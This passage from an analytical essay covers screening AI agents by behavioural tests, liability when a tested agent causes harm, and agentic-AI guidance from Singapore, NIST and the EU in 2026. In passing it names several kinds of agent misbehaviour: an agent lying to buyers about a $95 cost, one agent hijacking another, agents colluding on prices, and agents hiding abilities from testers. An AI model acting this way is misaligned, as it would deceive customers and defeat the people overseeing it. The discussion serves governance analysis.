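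Retesting has to allow for real improvement without letting agents pass by luck. If a harmful agent has a 20% chance of passing each test independently, it has a 67% chance of passing at least one of five. The manufacturer could combine the results of all attempts on the same version instead of counting only the latest one. When the supplier changes the agent, it should explain what it changed, and the new version should face new scenarios of the kind the old one failed.

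### Harm by an agent that passed

A pass is limited evidence. Reid and colleagues point out that one example is enough to show that an agent can do something, but showing that it can't would require exhaustive testing. This is especially difficult if the other side has a reason to hide the ability. A pass therefore shouldn't transfer responsibility from the supplier to the tester.

If the supplier added the line telling its agent to make buyers believe the cost was $95, the supplier should answer for the resulting lies. If another company's agent hijacked the supplier's agent, that company may bear more of the blame. The developer of the underlying model might share responsibility for a fault it knew about and concealed. *Virtual Agent Economies* lists seven possible causes of harm, including faulty models, malicious requests, attacks by other agents and failed safeguards, and suggests that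 different parties may be liable for different ones.

The tester should be liable for its own errors, such as using a test it knew to be broken or advertising an accuracy that doesn't apply to the buyer's applicants. It shouldn't be liable for every later loss, because that would push it to fail almost every applicant, but complete immunity would remove a good reason to be careful. The manufacturer also keeps some responsibility, because it decided how large an order the agent could place after passing.

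Sometimes several agents cause harm together. If ten agents follow one another's price rises, each supplier can truthfully say that it never told its agent to collude. Tomašev and colleagues suggest treating a coordinated group of agents as one accountable entity, much as the law treats a company. This might help injured customers, who would no longer have to identify the agent at fault. But a loosely connected group of agents may lack the assets and directors that a company has. A shared insurance fund could pay the customers, as long as the suppliers had also agreed how to divide the cost.

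### Official guidance in late 2026

Singapore launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI on 22 January 2026. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as guidance for organisations on technical and non-technical measures for deploying agents responsibly. An update on 20 May added best practices and case studies on subjects including multi-agent systems and third-party agents, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). One of the framework's four parts covers assessing and limiting risks. A company could reasonably use a behavioural test for that purpose, but the guidance doesn't oblige it to screen agents by personality.

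The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has focused more on agents' identities and permissions. In February 2026, Booth and colleagues proposed a project to produce a practical guide based on commercially available technology (Hogan Lovells, *Shaping the future of AI security*). *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the proposal drew more than 600 formal responses. NIST also launched a wider AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February, which National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) links to a separate request for information on agent security. Identity standards would help a gatekeeper enforce an exclusion, but not decide which dispositions justify one.

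The Australian study by Reid and colleagues prescribes no specific controls and makes no policy recommendations, so it creates no duty to screen.

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems mainly by their uses and the risks they create for people. It has no rule that specifically requires or permits a company to screen another company's agent by personality, and its ban on social scoring covers the scoring of people, not of software. A refusal could still be unlawful if it breaches the company's contract with the agent's supplier or competition law.
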